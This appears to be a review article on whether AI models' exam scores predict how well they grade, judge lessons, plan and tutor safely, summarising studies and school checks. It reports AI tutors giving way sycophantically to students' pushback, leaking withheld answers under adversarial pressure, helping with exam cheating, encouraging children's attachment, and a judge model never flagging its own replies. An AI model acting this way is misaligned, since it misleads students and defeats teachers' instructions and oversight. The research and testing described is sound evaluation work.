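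The existing trials therefore show only that students can learn from tutors built on models that do well on exams. In some trials students learned nothing extra from such models, and with GPT Base in Turkey they learned less. No one knows how much students would gain from further improvement in the models' exam scores.

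## Do exam scores show how well a model will grade, plan or judge lessons?

The trials so far put AI in front of students, but a classroom assistant works for the teacher, marking answers, planning lessons or judging a lesson from its transcript. The ability to solve problems should help most with marking, since a marker who can't solve 3(x + 4) = 21 may not notice that 17/3 is wrong. It is less obvious how that ability would help with judging a lesson.

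### Grading students' work

A grading system succeeds if it gives each answer the mark that careful human markers would settle on. Researchers often measure this with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² o_ij / Σ (i − j)² e_ij

Here o_ij is the share of answers that received mark i from one marker and j from the other, and e_ij is the share expected by chance. Because the difference between marks is squared, a disagreement of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a disagreement of one. As with ordinary kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

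In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) had models mark 32,534 answers from mock GCSEs, practice versions of the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two qualified examiners had already marked every answer. The models received the question, the mark scheme, the answer and a one-line instruction. In *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. The table shows the best agreement between model and human marks in each case.

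| Work marked | AI and human markers | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| GCSE English | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GCSE mathematics | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| GCSE science | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Psychology, Cambridge | 0.62 | Not measured |
| Psychology, Nottingham | 0.42 | Not measured |
| Psychology, Manchester Metropolitan | 0.35 | Not measured |

On the GCSE papers, the best models agreed with the examiners more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. This is possible because each examiner's marks contain some random error. If kappa behaves like a correlation and the examiners' errors are independent, an error-free marker's kappa with an examiner would be the square root of the examiners' kappa with each other, or 0.81 in English, 0.92 in mathematics and 0.83 in science. The best models seem to be more consistent than a single examiner but below these values. All three researchers work for Medly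 AI, the company whose mock exams supplied the data, and they picked the best model in each subject after seeing the results. The English figure is based on only eight questions.

The psychology results were much worse, perhaps because a mark for a long assignment depends on more than a mark scheme can specify. They also varied between universities, even though the models and type of prompt were the same. Differences in the mix of good and bad assignments explained only about an eighth of the gap in average error between Manchester Metropolitan and Cambridge. Good agreement at one university is therefore weak evidence of good agreement at another.

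All three models gave marks closer to the middle of the scale than the human markers did. When the human marks for two assignments differed by ten points, the models' marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. The models gave about 12 points too many to assignments that humans marked below 50, and about 12 too few to those marked 70 or higher. Some of this is unavoidable because the highest and lowest human marks partly reflect luck. But it matters for students close to failing, and a second model would be a poor check because all three erred in the same direction on 63 percent of assignments, compared with 19 percent if their errors had been independent.

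### Does a better solver mark better?

Models' marking of short answers has not improved as quickly as their exam scores. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of short-answer scoring, reports that models have come close to the maximum score on other benchmarks but not on this task. Fox and colleagues found that a model's size did not predict how well it marked. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, marked the English answers better than Claude Opus 4.8, which tied for first place on the 2026 gaokao.

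The mark scheme may explain part of this, since it gives a model that is weak at solving problems much of the knowledge it lacks. Solving ability should matter more when the model has to decide how many marks to deduct for a mistake. *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026) found some evidence of this. Models that solved more physics problems tended to make smaller errors when marking imperfect handwritten solutions, though the correlation was only moderate.

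But a model that can solve a problem doesn't always use that ability when marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. Without an answer key, the models' combined marks were off by an average of 12.7 percent of the marks available. The correct key reduced the error to 8.3 percent. A false key, with changes such as a flipped sign or a number multiplied by ten, raised it to 31.6 percent.

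The models could mark most of these answers reasonably well unaided, so they could often have detected that the key was wrong. However, the prompt instructed them to compare each answer with the key and be strict, so part of this error comes from following those instructions. A mistake in a key that a teacher uploads is still likely to affect marks across the whole class.

A student can also talk a model out of a correct judgment. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of straight bars like those in some bridges. The models solved between 64.5 and 97 percent of the problems, but every model found at least 90 percent of the errors that the researchers had planted in students' work. Weak solvers were therefore nearly as useful as strong ones for finding these errors.

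The models differed much more when a student presented a correct solution and insisted that it was wrong because friends, the professor and the textbook all had another answer. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected between 1.6 and 50 percent of these correct solutions. Solving accuracy only partly predicted which models gave in. Apostolakis and colleagues did not ask about the same correct work in neutral words, so some models might have rejected it even without pressure. The researchers also planted only two kinds of error, in otherwise tidy solutions, and real homework is messier.

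### The right mark for the wrong reason

A marker can give the same marks as other people without assessing the same qualities. For example, longer essays tend to be better, so a program that only counted words would agree with human markers to some extent. But it would give too low a mark to a short essay with an excellent argument, and its feedback would be useless.

Corsi and colleagues looked for this by measuring 33 features of the writing, including length, vocabulary and sentence structure. Together with the university, these features explained 38.5 percent of the variance in the models' combined marks and 11.1 percent in the human marks. Averaging three models' marks removes random variation, which raises the first figure, but it was still 32 to 37 percent for single models. The human marks may also contain more random error, which no feature could explain. Sentence complexity gives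 clearer evidence that the models and humans had different reasons for their marks. Writing with more complex sentences tended to get higher marks from the models, but sentence complexity had no detectable relationship with the human marks.

Yeadon and colleagues found that models can give physics essays marks close to human ones without being able to tell good work from bad. After the models had seen five sets of essays with their human marks, their combined marks were off by an average of 3.2 points out of 100, less than half the average difference of 6.8 points between two human markers. Yet the models' ranking of the students' work was almost unrelated to the human ranking.

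The five human markers hardly agreed on the ranking either, with an average rank correlation of 0.05. When markers disagree this much, their average mark is nearly the same for every student. By a rough calculation, giving every student the overall average, without reading any of their work, would have been off by little more than 2 points, a smaller error than the models made. A small average error therefore doesn't prove that a system can grade.

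An AI marker's reasons matter even when its marks are close to a human's. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge in Education*, built a marking system for an Australian exam-preparation website. It turns the official syllabus and marking guidelines into criteria for each question, then marks the answer against them. They tested it on 37 questions marked by a single tutor. GPT-5, prompted directly with the syllabus and five marked examples, reached a weighted kappa of 0.64 with the tutor's marks, which was closer agreement than the system achieved.

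The result was the opposite for the written reasons. LLM judges rated the system's reasons above GPT-5's on 19 questions, below them on one, and equal on the rest. They rated the system's reasons above the tutor's on 26 questions and never below. But no teachers took part in the comparison, and the judging criteria came from the same official principles that the system follows, which gave it an advantage.

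One disagreement was over a four-mark question that asked students to discuss the consequences of a worsening trade position. The tutor gave full marks and called the answer a model response. The system gave one mark because the answer covered only negative consequences. The official glossary lets students give points for "and/or" against, but the researchers had set the system to require both sides. The software would apply this wrong rule to every student, while a human marker might relent for a good answer.

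Since the launch, people have changed the marks on 92 of the 3,166 answers marked on the website. This low rate doesn't show that they agreed with the other marks, because they may not have checked them.

### Students' language and background

If a model gives higher scores for complex sentences that human markers ignore, it may disadvantage students who write in a second language. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of the open model Gemma 3, trained for marking, to score 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The testing company had sorted the essays into low, medium and high bands. Within every band, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to writers whose first language was East Asian.

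This pattern may reflect bias, but with only three bands, the European-language writers in each band could also have written somewhat better essays on average. A cleaner test changes only the information about the student. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* gives an example in which ChatGPT wrote different feedback on identical work depending on whether the prompt described the student as White or Black. One example doesn't show how often this happens.

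Human feedback is not a neutral standard either. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) describes earlier research in which teachers gave minority students too much praise and held back useful criticism. Software can sometimes be fairer. In the Australian study, the tutor called a badly misspelled answer incomprehensible and gave it no marks. The marking system recognised that the student meant tax avoidance and environmental damage, and gave the answer one mark out of four.

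An exam score provides no information about how well a model will grade, plan or judge lessons, because the model answers the questions itself and no student is involved. To check for bias in grading, a school could give the model the same answers with different student names, or with errors typical of second-language writers added, and see whether the marks for content change.

### Judging a lesson

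Schools observe lessons to evaluate and coach teachers. An AI that rates lessons succeeds if it gives high ratings to the teaching that helps students learn most. It is easier to check whether the AI agrees with expert observers, but those observers may reward things that make little difference to learning.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, compared models' ratings of lessons with observers' ratings and with students' learning. They gave 16 models transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons from a study of about 350 teachers in four American school districts. Each model rated seven aspects of the teaching, using three prompts. The main analysis covers four of these aspects: managing behavior, leading discussion, using precise mathematical language and dealing with students' errors. For example, a teacher who finds out why a student multiplied only the x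 by 3 should score higher on dealing with errors than one who simply corrects the mistake. Trained observers had rated the same lessons from video.

Hardy and Kim measured learning by value-added, an estimate of how much a teacher contributes to students' progress. A statistical model predicts students' end-of-year scores from their earlier scores, their background and their classmates. If the model predicts a class average of 70 and the class averages 73, the teacher's value-added is 3 points. The estimates are noisy because classes are small and the model can't include everything that affects a child's year. Hardy and Kim therefore used estimates from two different tests and corrected for the noise.

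They compared the ratings with Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the lessons. Suppose there are three lessons:

| Lesson | Model's rating | Observers' rating | Teacher's value-added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | +3 |

Three lessons form three pairs. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

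The model and the observers both put A above B and A above C, but they disagree about B and C, so τ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. The model and the value-added measure agree only that A is above B, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. This model would look fairly good to an observer, yet it mostly prefers the lessons of teachers whose students learn less. (When a rating is tied, the pair adds nothing to the top of the fraction, and the formula reduces the bottom to compensate.)

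The real models often behaved like this one. Their ratings were closer to one another's than to the observers', and models that agreed more with the observers did not produce ratings that correlated better with learning. Many of the correlations with learning were negative. For ratings of how teachers dealt with students' errors, the typical τ was about −0.15, which means that, leaving ties aside, the model gave the higher rating to the lesson with the lower value-added in more than 57 of every 100 pairs. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than similar models that don't.

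Hardy and Kim then tested whether knowledge of teaching helps. They combined the ratings of several models, giving more weight to models that scored higher on the Pedagogy Benchmark, the teachers' exam. This did not improve agreement with learning and often made it worse. For dealing with errors, τ fell from about −0.15 to −0.28. Weighting by scores on mathematics benchmarks or MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, led to the same conclusion.

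This is the most direct evidence on whether exam scores identify good judges of teaching, but it doesn't show that models with higher scores are worse judges. If the models' benchmark scores are close, a weighted average is almost the same as a plain one. Averaging cancels the models' separate errors and leaves the ones they share, so averaging alone could produce the fall. Keeping only the ratings on which three models agreed didn't help either, as τ for managing behavior often fell below −0.2.

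A school may not be able to solve the problem by finding a better model or prompt. Hardy and Kim estimate that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15 percent of the variation in the error, which they define as the squared gap between a model's rating and the teacher's value-added. Another 33 percent came from how particular models, or pairings of model and prompt, performed on particular transcripts. The choice of model therefore affects individual ratings, but a model that does better on one lesson may do worse on the next.

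The observers' own ratings hardly tracked learning, with τ between 0.02 and 0.12. Their ratings for dealing with errors, the aspect where weighting took τ to −0.28, also failed two of the seven checks Hardy and Kim used to see whether the ratings contained any information about learning. Noise alone would pull τ toward zero rather than below it, but an unmeasured difference between the classes could explain the negative values. The models also read only a short part of a lesson and didn't see the classroom, while value-added covers a whole year. The lessons were all in American elementary mathematics, and a model that rates teaching badly might still tutor well.

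### Planning lessons and supporting tutors

A lesson plan succeeds if students learn from the lesson, and an AI planner should also save the teacher time. The planner needs less subject mastery than a tutor that students use alone, because the teacher reads the plan first and can correct it.

The National Foundation for Educational Research ran a randomized trial of ChatGPT in 2024 with 259 science teachers in 68 English secondary schools. Teachers who used ChatGPT with a guide spent 31 percent less time on planning, saving about 25 minutes a week. A panel reviewed a sample of lesson materials without knowing which teachers had used ChatGPT, and found no difference in quality between the two groups. The trial did not measure what students learned.

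*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes an experiment in which one group of students had lessons planned entirely by ChatGPT and another had lessons planned by teachers. Their final test scores did not differ significantly (t = 0.851, p = 0.400), and the paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the t and p values imply that only about 40 students took part, too few to rule out a difference of more than half a standard deviation.

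*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes a much larger trial, with 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their own students, and the students did better in supervised, in-person exams. Their engagement and course ratings did not change. The result contrasts with the lower grades in the Maryland trial, where the university supplied one assistant for many courses. It is evidence for letting instructors design the tools, but not for any particular model.

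AI can also help a human tutor during a session. Stanford University's Tutor CoPilot, which is built on GPT-4, suggests replies that the tutor can use, edit or ignore. In a 2024 randomized trial with about 900 tutors and 1,800 students, students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic if their tutor had the system. The gain was 9 points for students of the lowest-rated tutors. Tutors with the system asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. GPT-4 gave away the answer in nearly half of its replies on MRBench, so its instructions and the human tutor probably mattered as much as the model in the trial.

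In the British trial of LearnLM, the model drafted messages and expert tutors checked them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports that the tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts after changing at most a character or two. A tutoring service could measure this approval rate for each model it is considering.

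## What must be checked before an AI tutor is safe for students?

In the British trial of LearnLM, an expert read every message before a student saw it. Most students who use an AI tutor have no one checking its messages, so their school has to find out beforehand how the tutor will behave. An exam score helps little with this, because exams don't test how the tutor responds to students who are young, upset or in a hurry to finish.

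Factual errors and biased grading also harm students, and a school can check for both with the methods described earlier. The harms below need separate tests because a model can cause them even if it answers every exam question correctly.

### Agreeing with a student's mistake

Suppose the student who wrote 3x + 4 = 21 answers the tutor's correction with "My notes say I'm right." The tutor should stay friendly and keep to the correction, but a sycophantic tutor, one that agrees with people at the expense of accuracy, would give in. Training can encourage sycophancy because developers tune models on people's preferences among replies, and people often prefer agreeable ones.

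Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested AI tutors for sycophancy using 252 misconceptions from mathematics, science, economics and computing. A scripted student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. Only the last reply counts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14 percent of the exchanges, but to different kinds of pressure.

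| How the student pushes back | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Cites notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Uses advanced terms that don't apply at this level | 7.7% | 17.9% |

The true rates may be higher. Both models also judged all the replies. GPT-5.2 flagged 120 as sycophantic, none of them its own, while Claude flagged 634. Kasneci and Kasneci read the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and labeled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 of them sycophantic. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were sycophantic, the overall rate would be about 23 percent.

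These labels depend heavily on two researchers who were looking for sycophancy. The rates also describe only the reply after the pressure, so they may include mistakes the tutor had made before it. Giving way is sometimes reasonable, as when a student's notes follow the teacher's notation, so Kasneci and Kasneci count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or blurs a misconception that the tutor should correct.

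Stronger models seem to be somewhat less swayed by the answers students suggest. *Check My Work?* (2025) reports that the small model GPT-4.1-nano was up to 15 percent more accurate when a student mentioned the right answer, and less accurate by a similar amount when the student mentioned a wrong one. More capable models tended to shift less. But GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both strong models, and in the truss experiment, solving accuracy only partly predicted which models gave in.

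### Giving the answer to a student who presses for it

Most tutoring benchmarks are designed for a student who wants to learn. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) simulated students who only want the solution. The tutor had the correct answer to a GSM8K problem and was told not to reveal it, while the student kept pressing for it.

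The open models leaked the answer in a large share of these conversations. TutorRL-7B, a model trained for tutoring, was among the easiest to get the answer from. Even Qwen2.5-72B leaked about as readily as smaller models. GPT-5 was far better at withholding answers, though its hints sometimes left the student little to do. Greater capability may therefore help when it includes following instructions reliably.

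The measured leakage rate also depended on which model played the student. An ordinary model told to press for the answer often dropped the student role and solved the problem itself. Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer in 4 percent of conversations with that kind of student, but in 70 percent with a model that Zhao and colleagues had trained to keep pressing. A supplier's low leakage rate means little unless the supplier also explains how hard the test students pressed for answers.

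Two changes to the tutor reduced that 70 percent to 3 or 4 percent. One makes the model plan how to guide the student before it writes a reply. The other adds a second model that checks the reply and has it rewritten if it contains the answer. Neither change would affect the underlying model's exam score. Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether the hints were still useful, and the American trial with GPT-5 suggests that withholding the answer isn't always best for learning.

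### From single replies to long conversations

Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTutors*, tested a much wider range of harms, including many that a correct and clear reply can cause.

The benchmark has 3,135 single requests and 2,820 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Hazra and colleagues started with ordinary problems and had a language model turn each one into a request that invites a particular harm, for example by asking for a shortcut. In the conversations, the student begins with a normal question and pushes a little further toward the harm on each of five to eight turns. GPT-5.2 then removed requests it did not classify as unsafe for learning, and people checked samples of the rest.

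Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model) each labeled every response as harmful or not. The harm rate is the share of responses that the majority labeled harmful. Two doctoral students with teaching experience also labeled a sample of responses, and Hazra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76.

The benchmark divides 48 specific risks into 11 categories. The table gives the average harm rate of the ten open models, counting the three subjects equally.

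| Category | Typical harm | Single replies | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | The student gets a result without doing the thinking | 73% | 86% |
| Epistemic | The student takes the tutor's word without reasons or sources | 70% | 62% |
| Metacognitive | The student stops checking their own work | 77% | 90% |
| Motivational | Shortcuts replace curiosity and persistence | 70% | 75% |
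| Developmental and equity | The help doesn't suit the student's level, language or culture | 56% | 69% |
| Instructional alignment | The help drifts away from the aim of the lesson | 73% | 70% |
| Behavioral | The tutor does the assignment | 76% | 80% |
| Ethical | The student passes off the tutor's work as their own | 71% | 75% |
| Informational | The content is false or misleading | 61% | 12% |
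| Reflective | The student accepts a smooth answer without weighing others | 77% | 82% |
| Pedagogical relationship | The student trusts the tutor too much, depends on it or gets attached to it | 19% | 78% |

The paper's most striking result comes from the last row, where Hazra and colleagues report a rise from 17.7 to 77.8 percent, using slightly different averages. They report a much smaller rise in average harm overall, about 6 percentage points in physics and chemistry and 11 in mathematics. False and misleading content became much rarer in long conversations.

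Hazra and colleagues wrote the long conversations separately from the single requests and designed them to escalate, so the difference could come from the pressure rather than the length. To tell which, they would have to make the same request at the start of one conversation and at the end of another.

The rates do not describe ordinary homework sessions, because every request was designed to provoke a harmful reply. "Harm" is also a broad label. In chemistry, Qwen2.5-72B gave away the answer in 38 percent of single replies, but the judges found cognitive harm in 66 percent of its replies in that category.

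The benchmark's results can also show whether stronger models are safer. The next table averages the results across all 11 categories and three subjects for the four Qwen models, which differ mainly in size, and for GPT-5-mini, the only closed model tested.

| Model | Single replies | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62% | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60% | 79% |
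| Qwen2.5-72B | 60% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 34% | 76% |

Larger Qwen models were slightly safer in single replies. In long conversations, the 72B model was safer than the 7B model in almost every category, but the 32B model was nearly as bad as the 7B model, and the 14B model was as good as the 72B. GPT-5-mini caused about half as much harm as the other models in single replies but lost that advantage entirely in long conversations. Its percentages imply that it took part in only about half as many conversations as the others, but the smaller sample can hardly explain a rise of more than 40 points. A school that tested GPT-5-mini only with single questions would have greatly overestimated its safety.

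Most of the other models date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Growing dependence on help

When a tutor does a step for a student, the student misses practice at that step and has more reason to ask for help with it next time. This may be why the GPT Base group in Turkey did worse after losing access to the AI.

A benchmark can count the replies that invite students to depend on the AI, as SafeTutors does, but it can't observe whether they become dependent. A simulated student doesn't lose practice, and eight turns are too few for a habit to form. Measuring dependence requires testing real students repeatedly without the AI. A more capable model could make dependence worse because it can do more of the student's work.

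Some products have settings meant to limit direct answers, and a school should check whether students can bypass them. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports on tests of ChatGPT for Teens by the advocacy group Common Sense Media. The testers could leave Study Mode by choosing "Show me the answer," even during study hours that a parent had set. OpenAI said this was intentional, because it had designed study hours to be flexible after consulting education experts and teenagers. The setting may suit a family that wants a reminder, but it won't stop a student from getting homework answers.

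### Worse tutoring in other languages

A model learns most from the languages with the most text in its training data, usually English. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six models in English and six other languages on four teaching tasks: naming a student's misconception, choosing feedback, tutoring and grading translations.

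In the tutoring task, each model tutored a weaker model that held on to a wrong solution. The score combines s, the share of conversations in which the student reached the right answer, and a, the share in which it did so before the tutor revealed the answer:

score = 2sa / (s + a)

In Czech, the student tutored by GPT-4o reached the answer in 65.5 percent of conversations, but in 32.5 percent GPT-4o had already revealed it. This gives a = 33 percent and a score of about 44. The table shows four of the models.

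| Language | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 93 | 97 | 82 |
| Arabic | 91 | 84 | 90 | 75 |
| Ukrainian | 91 | 81 | 92 | 72 |
| Hindi | 91 | 72 | 93 | 74 |
| Farsi | 86 | 77 | 81 | 66 |
| Telugu | 50 | 59 | 40 | 3 |
| Czech | 44 | 70 | 44 | 3 |

The models' ranking in English poorly predicted which would do best in the languages where they scored lowest. Llama scored highest of the six models in English, but Gemini, which came fourth, scored highest in both Telugu and Czech. Telugu is rare online, which may explain the low scores. Czech is much more common, and when the researchers read the Czech conversations, they found that the models switched between formal and informal language so often that it was distracting.

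A multiple-choice test would have hidden the problem, because GPT-4o could pick a student's misconception from four options 97 percent of the time in Czech and 98 percent in English. It did worse at choosing feedback, even in English, where it was right 53 percent of the time. The models tended to pick the message that contained the correct answer instead of the one that addressed the student's mistake.

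Gupta and colleagues caution that they relied on machine translation, so they can't attribute every drop in performance to the model being tested. The weaker model that played the student may also have had trouble with Czech and Telugu. The tutors date from 2024 and early 2025. Current ones may do better, but a school can't infer that from their English scores.

### Unsuitable replies and emotional reliance among children

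A child may believe an AI tutor more readily than an adult would, and may tell it things unrelated to the lesson. The tutor can respond with content unsuitable for the child's age, miss a sign of distress, or present itself as a friend who is always there.

KORA is a public benchmark for these risks. A language model plays a child in one of three age groups, from 7 to 17, and has a three-turn conversation with the model being tested. An LLM judge then grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. Models did best on bias and hate, which developers have worked on for years. They scored 28 percent on mental health, 27 percent on attachment to the AI, 16 percent on academic dishonesty and 14 percent on "cognitive atrophy," the risk that a child stops thinking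 for themselves.

Newer models don't consistently score better on KORA. OpenAI's score rose by nearly 40 points between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, but fell with GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and scores fell by about 11 points across three successive Grok models. Only Anthropic's models improved steadily.

Telling the model the child's age helped more than many of these upgrades did. Every model improved, by an average of 26 points according to Herlin. That average is hard to reconcile with the gains listed for individual categories, which range from 8 to 27 points, but the scores clearly rose. The gain for psychological and emotional safety was only 14 points. A school can ask whether its supplier tells the model the students' ages.

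The scores depend on the judge. KORA's default judge is GPT-5.2, which rated none of its own replies as sycophantic in Kasneci and Kasneci's test. Cohere Labs Community's *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* compares five judges of AI companions for young children. GPT-5.4 passed 16 percent of the replies, while each of the others passed between 33 and 39 percent. But it ranked the replies in much the same order as the other judges did, so a ranking is safer to use than a pass rate.

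Researchers have also begun to build tests for more specific needs. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) focuses on children aged 7 to 11, and *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognize a risk to a child before it becomes explicit.

Students use a product that adds its own instructions, filters and settings to a model. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covers 11 apps, which failed in 47 percent of 1,144 conversations. One told a lonely 10-year-old, "I'd choose you every day." Another took a stressed student through the answers during a live exam. Apps built for schools did better than companion apps and general assistants. The best predictor of safety was whether the app avoided flattering the child, so the sycophancy that makes a tutor worse at correcting mistakes may also encourage children to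 become attached to it.

According to KORA, each app had only four conversations per risk. An app that failed half the time on some risk would still have about a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four. The results therefore give a fair picture of the apps as a group but can't show that a particular app is safe on a particular risk. The conversations were also too short to show an attachment that builds over weeks.

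Common Sense Media's tests use people instead of a simulated child. Its staff and child-safety experts hold the conversations on accounts set to a specific age, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter*. The institute is part of Common Sense Media and gets some of its money from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full control over what it publishes.

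In tests with more than 4,000 prompts, ChatGPT for Teens generally refused to give instructions for self-harm, but it missed more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought a teenager needed a referral to crisis support. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, testers could talk about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour without triggering an alert to the parent. Fried also reports OpenAI's reply that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. OpenAI added that its own, larger data showed an increase in the hotline information displayed to users under 18.

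Whichever side of this dispute is right, a school should test alerts on accounts that have been linked for at least a day, and ask how long the protections take to start working.

### Loss of privacy

The features that help a tutor adapt to a student also collect more information about that student. A tutor that keeps a record of months of mistakes can choose better exercises, but someone has to store that record, and a child may add a home address or a family problem to it without being asked.

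Test conversations can show how a tutor reacts when a child shares personal details. Ten of the 11 apps that KORA tested accepted a child's full name, home address and school routine without warning the child. A more capable model may be better at giving that warning, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were near the top of KORA's ranking for online safety. But no model can control how long the company keeps the data or who else receives it. To find that out, a school has to read the contract and privacy policy and check the account settings. KORA's 22 product checks cover some of this, along with sign-up and safety features.

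### What authorities require

Legal and official standards require very little that resembles an exam score. The European Union's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use. Its high-risk uses in education are admissions, evaluating what students have learned, deciding what level of education they should get, and watching for cheating in tests. Evaluation counts as high-risk even when it is only used to steer a student's learning. A tutor that marks answers and chooses the next unit could therefore be high-risk, while one that only gives explanations on request might not be.

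Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. The accuracy statement is the closest these rules come to an exam score, but it must cover the system's intended purpose. For a system that grades essays, that would mean how closely it agrees with careful markers rather than how well it does on exams itself. The Act became law in 2024 and originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, so schools and suppliers should check which date now applies. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned the use of AI to infer students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons.

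The UK Department for Education has product safety standards for generative AI in schools, which it expanded in January 2026. The older parts cover areas such as filtering, monitoring, security and data protection. The newer parts cover students' cognitive, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation. They address the harms in this section much more directly than any exam benchmark does.

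In the United States, the federal children's privacy rule, COPPA, requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of its latest amendments, which require a written policy on how long they keep children's data. The rule does not cover teaching quality.

### An order of checks for a school

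A school might want an algebra tutor for 120 students aged 12 and 13, a few of whom speak Ukrainian better than English. It should begin with checks that require few resources and don't involve students, so that it can reject a bad tutor before any student uses it.

To check subject accuracy, a school can use published exam scores to shorten its list of candidate tutors. It should then give the finished product about 300 questions from its own course, including photographs of handwritten work. If the tutor's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent questions is (1 − p)^n, which is about 5 percent when p = 3/n. If the tutor makes no errors on 300 questions, the school can therefore be 95 percent confident that the error rate on similar questions is no higher than 1 percent, though the tutor could still teach badly.

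**Tutoring behavior.** Teachers can play the student, using wrong answers from last year's homework. They should make different mistakes on the same problem and see whether the tutor's questions change. They should also insist that a wrong answer is right, and keep asking for the solution. The conversations should be as long as real ones, and a fluent speaker should repeat some of them in Ukrainian. If the tutor gives away no answers in 60 conversations, the same formula rules out a leakage rate above 5 percent, but only for students who press no harder than the teachers did.

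Adults should first test whether an AI tutor is safe for the students' age group by holding risky conversations with it themselves, using accounts registered to 12-year-olds and the settings students will have. They can mention distress, offer personal details and treat the tutor as a friend. Someone should also confirm that alerts reach a member of staff and that the school can have students' data deleted. A few students can then try the tutor with a teacher in the room, to see whether they understand it and what they type without a script. These checks can rule out failures that happen often in the situations tried, but not rare failures or an attachment that takes months to form.

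**A small trial.** As Adak and colleagues point out, claims about learning require real learners. The school could randomly choose 60 of the students to practice with the tutor for a few weeks while the other 60 spend the same time on their usual exercises. All 120 then take a paper test without AI, and another one a month later. If earlier test scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the new ones and the school adjusts for them, the margin of error is

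1.96 × √((2/60) × (1 − 0.7²)) ≈ 0.26 SD

If the trial found no difference, it would rule out a loss or gain of more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. Several schools could pool their results to detect smaller effects. The trial would also show whether students use the tutor at all.

Once the tutor is in use, staff should read a random sample of conversations every month and track how often students try a problem before asking for help. A regular test without AI would show whether students are becoming dependent on the tutor. This monitoring can't prevent the first case of a harm, but it can keep a common one from going unnoticed all year. If the supplier switches to a new model, the school should repeat the accuracy, behavior and safety checks before students use it, because several of the newer models in KORA's tests were less safe than the ones before them.
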